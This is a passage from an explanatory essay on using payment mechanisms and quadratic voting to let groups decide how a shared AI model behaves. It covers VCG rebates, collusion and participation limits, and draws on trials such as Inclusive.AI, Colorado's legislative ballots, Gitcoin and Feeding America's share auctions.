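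Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* points out another weakness. A party can end up worse off than if it had stayed away. Suppose the permissive model is already in use and party 2 can keep it by refusing to take part. If its stake is −0.4, it faces a 30% chance of a change that would cost it 0.4, and it expects to receive only 0.04 in payment. It therefore expects to lose about 0.08 by taking part and should refuse. Before the parties know their stakes, though, each expects to gain 0.17, so both would sign a contract binding them to the mechanism, even though one of them might later regret it.

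### Returning part of the money

Cavallo's method keeps the stronger kind of honesty and returns as much money as possible without risking a deficit. For each party, the provider works out the smallest total it could have collected across all the reports that party might have made, and gives the party an equal share of that amount. Because the calculation covers every report the party might have made, the party can't affect its own rebate.

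This works well in an auction for one item. In Cavallo's example, four bidders value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8, and 6.5 of it goes back to the bidders. The winner would still have to pay something no matter how any one bidder changed its bid, so every bidder gets a rebate.

In the three-group example, the same rule returns nothing, because any one group could have reported preferences that left nobody pivotal, whatever the others report. Group 2, for example, could have asked for the cautious model with a claim of 20. The cautious model would then have won with or without group 1, and nobody would have paid. So the smallest possible total is zero for every group. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) proves that the rule never returns anything when participants decide whether to build a shared project and would split its cost equally.

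The provider can do a little better if it already knows which side each group is on. Suppose it knows for certain that groups 2 and 3 favour the permissive model, but not how strongly. Without group 2's claim of 30, group 1 would still have paid 10. Whatever group 3 claimed, the provider would have collected at least 20. Group 2 therefore gets back a third of 10 and group 3 a third of 20, which returns 10 of the 40 collected. Group 1 gets no rebate, because nobody would have paid if it had claimed nothing.

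Martin Bailey's earlier scheme refunds more but can leave the provider with a deficit, according to Cavallo. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, look for rebates that come as close to balance as possible, but for auctions of separate items. For shared decisions, Guo and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Hervé Moulin, which applies when a group chooses among options that cost nothing. If a truthful, efficient scheme without deficits leaves the participants as a whole better off than VCG in some cases, it must leave them worse off in others.

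A scheme can still do better than VCG in the worst cases by doing worse in others. Mingyu Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, studies a project with a known cost and measures the share of the best possible welfare that participants are sure to keep. For three participants, the best guarantee is two thirds. Guo's new mechanism estimates each participant's report from everyone else's, then estimates the error of that estimate, and so on, with a small surcharge to prevent deficits. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of participants $n$ grows, but the bound on the loss shrinks only like $1/\log\log n$. To halve $1/\log\log n$ from its value at a thousand participants, $n$ must grow to about $5 \times 10^{20}$. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that everybody gains by taking part.

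Fine-tuning leaves more room for rebates than a choice between two fixed models, because each group moves the shared model by degrees. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention that balance is possible for certain quadratic utilities, and a small shift in training is close to quadratic. Take the emergency ward and the psychiatric clinic with one member each, a drift constant of 1 and an even starting split. VCG payments collect about 0.06 from the two of them. The provider could instead charge group $i$

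$$p_i = m_j + \ln\cosh d_j - \frac{d_j}{2}\tanh d_j - W_{-i}(\theta^*),$$

where $m_j$ is the average score the other group gives the starting model, $d_j$ is the gap between that group's two scores, and $W_{-i}(\theta^*)$ is the training objective without group $i$'s scores, as before. Honesty is still the best strategy, because only the last term depends on group $i$'s report, and the total is never negative. With honest reports the provider collects 0.009 instead of 0.06.

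However, some charges become negative. If the clinic rated both answers equally, it would receive about 0.03, so groups with no interest in the model would have a reason to join. The saving also shrinks as the groups' stakes grow relative to the drift constant, because training then comes close to an either/or choice.

### Ignoring one group and paying it

A provider can balance the budget exactly if it leaves one group out of the decision and gives that group the money. Nath and Sandholm call this group a "sink". They prove that every truthful, budget-balanced mechanism must have at least one sink if it doesn't use chance and treats all options alike.

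| Sink | Bids of the others, cautious to permissive | Model | Payment to the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 to 40 | permissive | 0 |
| Group 2 | 50 to 10 | cautious | 10 |
| Group 3 | 50 to 30 | cautious | 30 |

Ignoring one group is a serious loss when there are three groups, but it rarely changes the result when there are a thousand. The worst possible loss per participant shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of participants. Choosing the ignored group, or sink, at random halves the worst case when there are two options. In Nath and Sandholm's tests with real data from two applications, the loss from a simple random scheme was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

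The provider could also give the money to a charity. The groups would then have no reason to lie unless they cared about the charity, but they would lose all of the 40. Any recipient has a reason to make a deal with the losing side. If group 3 receives the money, group 2 can claim 49 instead of 30 and raise group 3's income by 19, which the two can share.

### When everybody has to agree

Balancing the budget is even harder when participation is voluntary. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, in general, no scheme can always reach the efficient result, balance its budget and leave every party willing to take part, even if it requires only the weaker, average kind of honesty. Their result applies when one group wants to buy a change in the model from another group that is entitled to keep the model as it is. Some worthwhile deals will fail because the buyer understates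 what the change is worth and the other group overstates what it would lose.

When many people are involved, nearly all such deals can fail. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that everybody has to accept, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the chance that an efficient change goes ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even if everyone knows the change is efficient.

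Suppose a change to a public assistant would be worth $6 to half its users and would cost the other half $4, and nobody else can tell which users gain. The average gain is $1 per user, and with 100 users the change is worthwhile about 98% of the time. Everyone has to consent, so anyone who loses $4 needs at least $4 in compensation. But a user who gains can pretend to lose, and in a large crowd that lie hardly reduces the chance that the change happens. To remove the incentive to lie, the scheme has to pay people who gain almost as generously as people who lose, which leaves nobody to fund the payments.

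Let $q$ be the chance that the change goes ahead and $\Delta$ the average amount by which one user's claim alters that chance. If the payments balance, honest users never expect to lose and nobody expects to gain by lying, then

$$q \le 1.25\,\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

The change therefore goes ahead at most about 10% of the time with 100 users and 1% with 10,000. This is a serious problem for Krier's idea that the agents of 10,000 residents could agree among themselves on a price for a factory's emissions.

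Unlike a company that relies on volunteers, a public authority can avoid the problem by collecting the money through taxes without asking for everyone's consent, even if that leaves some people worse off.

### If the provider keeps the money

The provider is the most convenient outsider to take the payments, and each group pays the provider in Sun and colleagues' design. But a provider that keeps VCG payments earns more when its customers disagree. If all three groups wanted the cautious model, none would be pivotal and the provider would collect nothing.

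A provider in this position has a reason to withhold compromises. Suppose it could also train a mixed model worth 45 to group 1, 25 to group 2 and 8 to group 3. The total value would rise from 50 to 78, and every group would do better than under its opponents' choice. But only group 1 would pay for its influence on the result, and it would pay 7, so the provider's income would fall from 40 to 7. For the same reason, the provider might refuse to sell the groups private copies, even though these would end the conflict.

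The provider could also invent a fourth group that claims to value the permissive model at 9. The cautious model would still win by a margin of 1, but group 1's charge would rise to 49. To guard against this, the groups need to know who the other bidders are, or an auditor has to check.

The incentive is weaker under the fine-tuning charge, because groups pay for drift as well as for conflict. If the ward and the clinic wanted the same answers equally strongly, they would still pay about 0.05 between them, compared with 0.06 when they want opposite ones.

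VCG payments are also a poor way to cover costs. Sun and colleagues describe their charges as a way to allocate the cost of training, but their formula doesn't include that cost. Stanford's *Aggregation* warns that VCG revenue can be low or zero. If the three groups agree on an expensive model, the provider gets nothing and still has to pay for the computing.

A fixed fee would solve this without encouraging lies, because it doesn't depend on anyone's report. The provider could even return the surplus by lowering the fee. If it expects to collect about 30 in charges each year, it can take 10 off each group's fee when the groups sign the contract. The provider then bears the risk that its estimate is wrong. But it mustn't base next year's discount on this year's charges, or group 2 would again have a reason to claim 39.

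### Two groups that both claim 1,000

VCG payments don't stop groups from lying together. If groups 2 and 3 each claim 1,000, the permissive model wins by 2,000 to 50. It would still have won if either one of them had been absent, so neither pays. Together they gain 40, and group 1 loses a result it values at 50.

This cartel lacks the incentive to cheat that often breaks cartels up. Once group 3 has claimed 1,000, group 2 gets the permissive model for free whatever it claims, so it gains nothing by going back on the deal. The groups also leave little evidence, because they don't need to pay each other or sign anything.

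The main risk is that somebody else does the same. Group 1 could register two departments separately and have each claim 1,500. The cautious model would then win by 3,000 to 2,000. But it would have lost if either department had been absent, so each would owe 500, and group 1 would pay a million dollars in total for a result worth $50,000. If each department had claimed 2,500 instead, both would have paid nothing. Once several parties collude, the result depends on who exaggerates the most.

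### Three hospitals and an open public

The surplus is a manageable nuisance for three hospitals under contract. They can sign before they know what they will disagree about, agree on a fixed discount and require the provider to offer compromises. Mailath and Postlewaite's result is about large groups, and three hospitals that have already committed don't need everyone's consent to each decision.

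Two of the three hospitals could ruin the scheme by colluding. They don't have to claim 1,000 each, since claims of 51 each would also win for free. A provider can reject a claim larger than a hospital's budget, but 51 may look reasonable. To prove that it was a lie, the provider would have to know how much the outcome was really worth to the hospital, which is what the charges were supposed to reveal. If two hospitals have the same owner, the provider can treat them as one bidder, which in the example would honestly claim 40 and lose. If two independent hospitals can easily coordinate, refining the formula won't help, and the three should settle the matter by negotiation or a vote.

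When the model is open to the public, the surplus matters much less, because the provider could pick a few hundred users at random, ignore their preferences and share the money among them, with little effect on the decision. But a scheme that needs every user's consent will block most worthwhile changes. Collusion also doesn't get harder as the number of honest users grows, unless the provider limits what each account may claim. Without a limit, two accounts that each claim a billion dollars could outbid a million users and pay nothing. With a limit of $100, a coalition would need many accounts, so the provider would also have to check that each one belongs to a different person.

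## How credit and token voting have worked in practice

Groups can spend voice credits only on votes, so no one has to decide who receives the money. People can still abuse credits through false accounts and secret deals, and theory can't show how often they try either, or whether ordinary voters can cope with a rule that sets the credits needed at the square of the number of votes. Several organisations have used credits or tradable tokens for real decisions, and one group of researchers has tried both on the question of how an AI model should behave.

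### A vote on what an image model should draw

The trials closest to this subject ran on a platform called Inclusive.AI. OpenAI funded it with one of ten $100,000 grants for ways to involve the public in setting rules for AI, described in its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The platform borrows its voting software from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run through shared records on a blockchain and whose members usually vote with tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Saggese, Kitzler and Haslhofer, 2025) describes DAOs that govern projects in finance, science and digital communities.

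In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan for a first round, and blind people in the United States for a second. OpenAI's DALL·E had responded to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" with an image of a woman as the nurse and a man as the CEO. Participants discussed the image with a chatbot and then with each other, before dividing tokens among four proposals: keep the model as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply each user's preferences, and add flags and tags to requests.

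The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the vote. Some voted under the quadratic rule. The rest used what the researchers call ranked voting, in which people also spread tokens over the options, but the tokens needed don't rise with the square of the votes. Under each rule, either everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants, called early adopters, held 80% of them, so each early adopter had 16 times as many tokens as a participant outside that group.

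The number of participants isn't entirely clear. The University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235, and the early report gives 183. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives 177. The report and the journal article have the same demographic percentages and satisfaction scores, and almost all the same coefficients. Both describe the same trial, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the report's results.

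### Whether the rule changed the result

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the voting rule or the distribution of tokens affected how people divided their tokens among the four proposals. Each p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the rule or the distribution had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

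| Comparison | Global South (102 people) | Blind users in the US (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic or ranked voting | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Equal tokens or 20/80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic or ranked, allowing the two factors to interact | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Equal or 20/80, allowing the two factors to interact | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The only significant effect came in the first round, when people under quadratic voting put about 11 percentage points less of their budget on using additional information about the user. The effect did not appear among the blind participants, and in the first round it is no longer significant when the analysis includes an interaction between the two factors. The article also describes the 0.08 in the last row as significant, but it isn't by the usual standard.

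In the first round, tracking users' preferences got the largest average share of tokens in all four versions of the vote. In the second round, flags and tags came first in three versions and tracking preferences in the other. According to the early report, different versions produced different winners, but each version had a separate group of only 18 to 27 voters, so a few people's tastes could easily account for the one different winner.

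The test also treats each person's division of tokens as one observation, however many tokens that person held, which is a serious flaw for the unequal distribution. For example, an early adopter who puts 80 tokens on option A counts as one observation, and so does each of four people who put all 5 of their tokens on option B.

| Way of counting | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of each person's tokens | 20% | 80% |
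| One vote per token | 80 votes | 20 votes |
| Quadratic rule | 8.9 votes | 8.9 votes |

The researchers' test uses the first row, in which A loses badly. If each token is a vote, A wins easily, and under the quadratic rule the two options tie. So the high p-values for the unequal distribution suggest that having more or fewer tokens didn't change people's preferences much, but they don't show whether the early adopters decided the result, which is the main worry about unequal tokens. In the example, the quadratic rule cuts the early adopters' influence from 80% to 50%, provided they vote from one account each.

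Even a clear difference between the winners wouldn't have shown which rule was better without a separate measure of how much each proposal mattered to each person. The vote also covered only one question, so participants couldn't concede one issue to win on another.

### Reading a presidential debate

A second trial concerned how a model should interpret political video. For *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 people in the United States and paid them $30 each. Participants watched GPT-4 interpret a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate, discussed its answer and voted on four changes. Each version of the trial had 27 to 30 people. The design was the same as in the first trial, except that the researchers called the comparison method weighted voting.

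| Average share of tokens | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

In every version, more specific facts came first and the analysis of emotions second. Sharma and colleagues describe these preferences as stable, yet they claim in their abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". Their evidence for this is mostly about what participants thought of the process, not about the outcomes.

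Republicans in the trial were also less likely than Democrats to vote for more facts and more likely to vote for a feedback loop, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second being just above 0.05 before rounding). A provider that settled the question with a vote would therefore want to know who had voted.

### What participants thought of the vote

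The evidence about perceptions is stronger, although less consistent than the papers' summaries suggest. Participants rated the process on agree-or-disagree scales. Some questions came from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. The clearest results follow.

| Trial | Comparison | What participants rated | Difference in rating | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
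| Images | Quadratic against ranked | Fairness | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Images | Quadratic against ranked | Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Images | Quadratic against ranked | Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Images | Equal tokens against 20/80 | Risk of unexpected outcomes | −0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Images | Equal tokens against 20/80 | Electoral democracy | +0.28 | 0.001 |
| Debate | Equal tokens against 20/80 | Political equality | +0.81 | below 0.001 |

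People's dislike of the unequal distribution is the most convincing finding in either trial, with large effects in both. It also fits the objection that people who must live under a common rule should have an equal say in it. But the researchers gave away the extra tokens, and no one could buy any. Participants might have felt differently about tokens that others had paid for, and could have resented them even more.

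The case for the quadratic rule is weaker. Participants in the image trial thought it fairer than ranked voting but rated it lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. The survey had 23 separate ratings, so about one of them would show a significant difference at the 0.05 level by chance even if the two rules were identical. Some ratings are also hard to interpret, such as "judicial constraints on the executive" in an online poll about pictures of nurses.

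In the image trial, participants were more likely to find the method a meaningful way to include their voice when quadratic voting was combined with equal tokens (an interaction of 0.62, p = 0.003). In the debate trial, the same combination got the lowest average rating of the four combinations for the voting process, at 3.89 out of 5, and quadratic voting with unequal tokens got the highest, at 4.17. Some of the published coefficients are hard to interpret. Both papers report that equal tokens reduced the fear of unexpected outcomes, but the coefficient is negative in one and positive in the other.

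Both papers claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. Neither trial included an ordinary ballot, so neither paper has direct evidence for this. People in the comparison groups could also show how strongly they felt by putting more tokens on one option.

### What happened to the models

None of these publications reports that OpenAI changed DALL·E or GPT-4 because of a vote. Participants in the image trial voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model", and on average gave 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately. Some were more doubtful, including a disabled participant who expected commercial needs and lack of time to get in the way.

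In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team that would build a system for collecting public input and run pilots with the grant winners' prototypes. The announcement did not mention any model that had changed. OpenAI funded the work, and Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* lists people from OpenAI among the collaborators, so the researchers had at least some connection to a company that could have acted on the result. Because the vote was not binding, participants had little reason to exaggerate or make deals, so the trials can't show how groups would behave if they had to use the winning model.

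Another project in the same programme ran into the problem that voice credits are meant to solve. According to OpenAI, each session of Collective Dialogues contained a small group who felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with. Several teams also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. A yearly budget of credits would suit voters whose opinions change this often only if they could save some credits for opinions they hadn't formed yet.

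The programme's trials were small for an assistant open to the public. *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, which questions the idea of participation behind OpenAI's call, reports that the call asked for experiments with at least 500 people. It also points out that nearly all the projects resembled Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. Inclusive.AI's credits were one of the few exceptions.

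### Colorado's spending ballot

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives have many more bills each spring than they can fund. In 2018 each member cast one vote for each of 15 bills. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* recounts that Chris Hansen, who chaired the spending committee, called the result a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, helped run the next year's ballot.

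In spring 2019 the House Democrats tried quadratic voting instead. Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) describes a version in which each lawmaker got 100 credits and a website that listed the bills. RadicalxChange reports that the vote produced a clear ranking of the bills and showed how steeply support fell from one to the next.

The Democrats kept using the system and extended it to the Senate, which is good evidence that busy people can use a squared price. It is weaker evidence that they chose better bills. Any rule that lets people give several votes to a favourite will produce wider gaps between the bills' totals than a rule that allows one vote each. The list of bills also changed between the two years, and nobody had an independent measure of which ones deserved the money. The ballot was advisory, so party leaders could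 ignore it.

The system's secrecy led to legal trouble. By 2022, lawmakers were voting anonymously through personal links over four days each April, and party leaders received a bar chart of the results. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) reported that the public never saw the results and that the practice might break the state's open government law. Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* reported that a Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024.

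The replacement looked more like the 2018 ballot. Each lawmaker could pick five tax-credit bills and a fixed number from other categories. Only 34 of 46 House Democrats and 12 of 23 Senate Democrats took part, and Republicans stayed out over concerns about transparency, Colorado Politics reported.

Colorado's experience shows a difficulty with using secret ballots to prevent vote buying. Lawmakers vote on behalf of other people, who are entitled to know how they voted. The same conflict would arise with a shared model. A citizen who votes on a public assistant can reasonably keep the vote secret, but a patients' association that spends credits for thousands of patients should have to tell them how it spent those credits. A hospital that wants to buy the association's support could then use the same information to check that it got what it paid for.

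In other ways the ballot resembles the hospitals' problem fairly well. The voters knew each other, met again every year and had many decisions to weigh against one another. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a smaller pilot on local spending and judges the method secure and practical for local government. But RadicalxChange promotes the method, and its judgment is about whether people can use the system. A spending list is also simpler than a model's behaviour, because lawmakers can fund one bill without changing the next, whereas training a model to be blunter about overdoses may make it blunter about everything.

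### Credits as a survey tool

Researchers have tested more directly whether credits reveal strong feelings. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can tick "strongly agree" on all ten issues without giving anything up. Under the credit system, the respondent has 100 credits, and the number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it. Eight votes on one issue use 64 credits, which leaves enough for only two votes on each of the other nine.

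Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned people to one kind of survey or the other. They found some initial evidence that credits give a clearer picture of the people who care most. In *I can show what I really like*, Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments, one on public opinion and one on product design. Their quadratic survey matched participants' preferences more closely than a rating scale did, as long as people had enough credits. This matters to a provider because too small a budget forces voters to drop issues they care about.

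In American opinion surveys, asking respondents to rate a policy and then say how important the issue is to them also helps identify who cares enough to act. Credits give a more consistent improvement, but the extra question takes a few seconds and doesn't require explaining square roots. A provider that only wants to learn what users care about could start with that question.

The extra question would stop working once the answers decided something, since anyone can call every issue very important. Surveys about credits are limited mainly for the same reason, because people who answer a survey have no reason to vote strategically, but groups that share a model would. The surveys therefore support the claim that credits can measure how much an honest person cares about one issue compared with another. *Does QVSR Improve Policy RLE* sets out a pilot to test whether policymakers who see such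 results make decisions that suit citizens better, which is a more useful question for a provider.

### False accounts and friendly donors at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, shows how people behave when a squared rule decides where real money goes. It uses quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting. People donate to projects they like, and a central fund adds a match. If donors give the amounts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ to a project, its match before the fund scales everything to fit its budget is

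$$\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2 - \sum_i c_i.$$

The formula rewards projects with many donors because broad support suggests that a project benefits many people, but it also rewards anyone who can pose as many donors.

| How a project receives $100 | Match before scaling |
|---|---|
| One account gives $100 | $0 |
| Four accounts give $25 each | $300 |
| A hundred accounts give $1 each | $9,900 |

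The incentive to create fake accounts is stronger than in a vote with a fixed budget, where splitting credits among four accounts only doubles the votes. Fake accounts became a persistent problem on Gitcoin, which responded with a system called Passport. Passport scores each account on evidence that it belongs to a distinct person, such as established accounts on other services.

Identity checks don't stop real people from coordinating. If two developers each give $100 to their own project, neither project receives a match. If each instead gives $50 to both projects, each project still gets $100 in donations but also earns a $100 match. Gitcoin therefore also adopted formulas that reduce the match when the same donors tend to support the same projects.

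That remedy would have a serious drawback for a shared model. People often vote alike because they have the same problem. The staff of an emergency ward would all want blunt answers about overdoses, and blind users would all want descriptions of the people in a picture. A formula that discounts similar voters can't easily distinguish such a group from a ring of friends. It would reduce the influence of the very minorities that credits are supposed to help, unless the provider had another way to recognise them.

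### How concentrated tokens become

People can buy most DAO tokens, and ownership has become concentrated. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, looked at ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. The figure is approximate, because one account may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers, and one person may own many accounts. Still, this distribution is far more unequal than the 20/80 split that bothered participants in the Inclusive.AI trials.

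Sharma and colleagues propose quadratic voting as a protection against such large holders, often called whales. The arithmetic partly supports the proposal. Suppose one voter in a hundred holds 90% of the tokens and the others share the rest equally. If each token is a vote, the whale decides everything. Under the quadratic rule, its share of the votes falls to about 23%.

But the whale can regain a majority by splitting the tokens across 12 accounts. Opening a blockchain account costs almost nothing and the owner can stay anonymous, so the squared price gives little protection on blockchains, where people most often suggest using it. Sharma and colleagues accept that fake accounts are a weakness and suggest biometrics or checks of physical identity documents. A provider that verified identities this way could simply give each person the same number of credits, which would also remove the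 whale's advantage.

Token voting is the closest existing example of selling influence, but large token holders, like large shareholders, lose money if the project does badly. By contrast, a company that bought 90% of the votes on a public assistant would lose very little when the assistant gave a stranger bad advice about benefits.

### Food banks that bid with shares

The most successful artificial currency belongs to Feeding America, which distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks in the United States. Until 2005, food banks waited their turn and took or refused whatever came up. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes could reach the front of the queue and be offered more potatoes. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped to design the replacement, has described how it works:

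- Each food bank gets an income of "shares", a currency that can only buy food within the system. The amount depends on how many poor people the food bank serves.
- Food banks bid shares for truckloads of food in sealed auctions, and the highest bid wins.
- The system returns the shares that winners spend to all the food banks, again according to need.
- Food banks can save their shares, and small ones can borrow.

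Food banks with generous local donors saved their shares for scarce goods, while others bought large amounts of food that sold for few shares. Prendergast estimated that the change made the food worth about a fifth more to the food banks. The estimate is based on their bids and does not measure meals served or clients' health. However, the system has also lasted two decades among organisations that were free to object.

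Shares work well for several reasons. Food banks make thousands of small decisions, so a saved share always has a use, as the theory of voice credits requires. The food banks are also known organisations, so it is hard to invent new ones. Finally, Feeding America sets budgets according to need, which it judges from the number of poor people in an area and can check without asking the food banks how much they care. This avoids much of the trouble caused by groups with little at stake but a full budget to spend.

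Three hospitals could copy these features more easily than the users of a public assistant. They might get credits in proportion to their number of patients and use them to bid for engineers' time, or on which speciality's documents the provider adds to the model next. As with truckloads of food, one hospital can have these things without imposing them on the others.

A food bank that loses the bidding for cereal can buy pasta instead, but a clinic that loses the vote on the model's answers about overdoses has to use the same blunt model as the ward. The number of patients would also be a poor measure of need, because a small clinic may treat most of the people whom a badly worded answer could harm.
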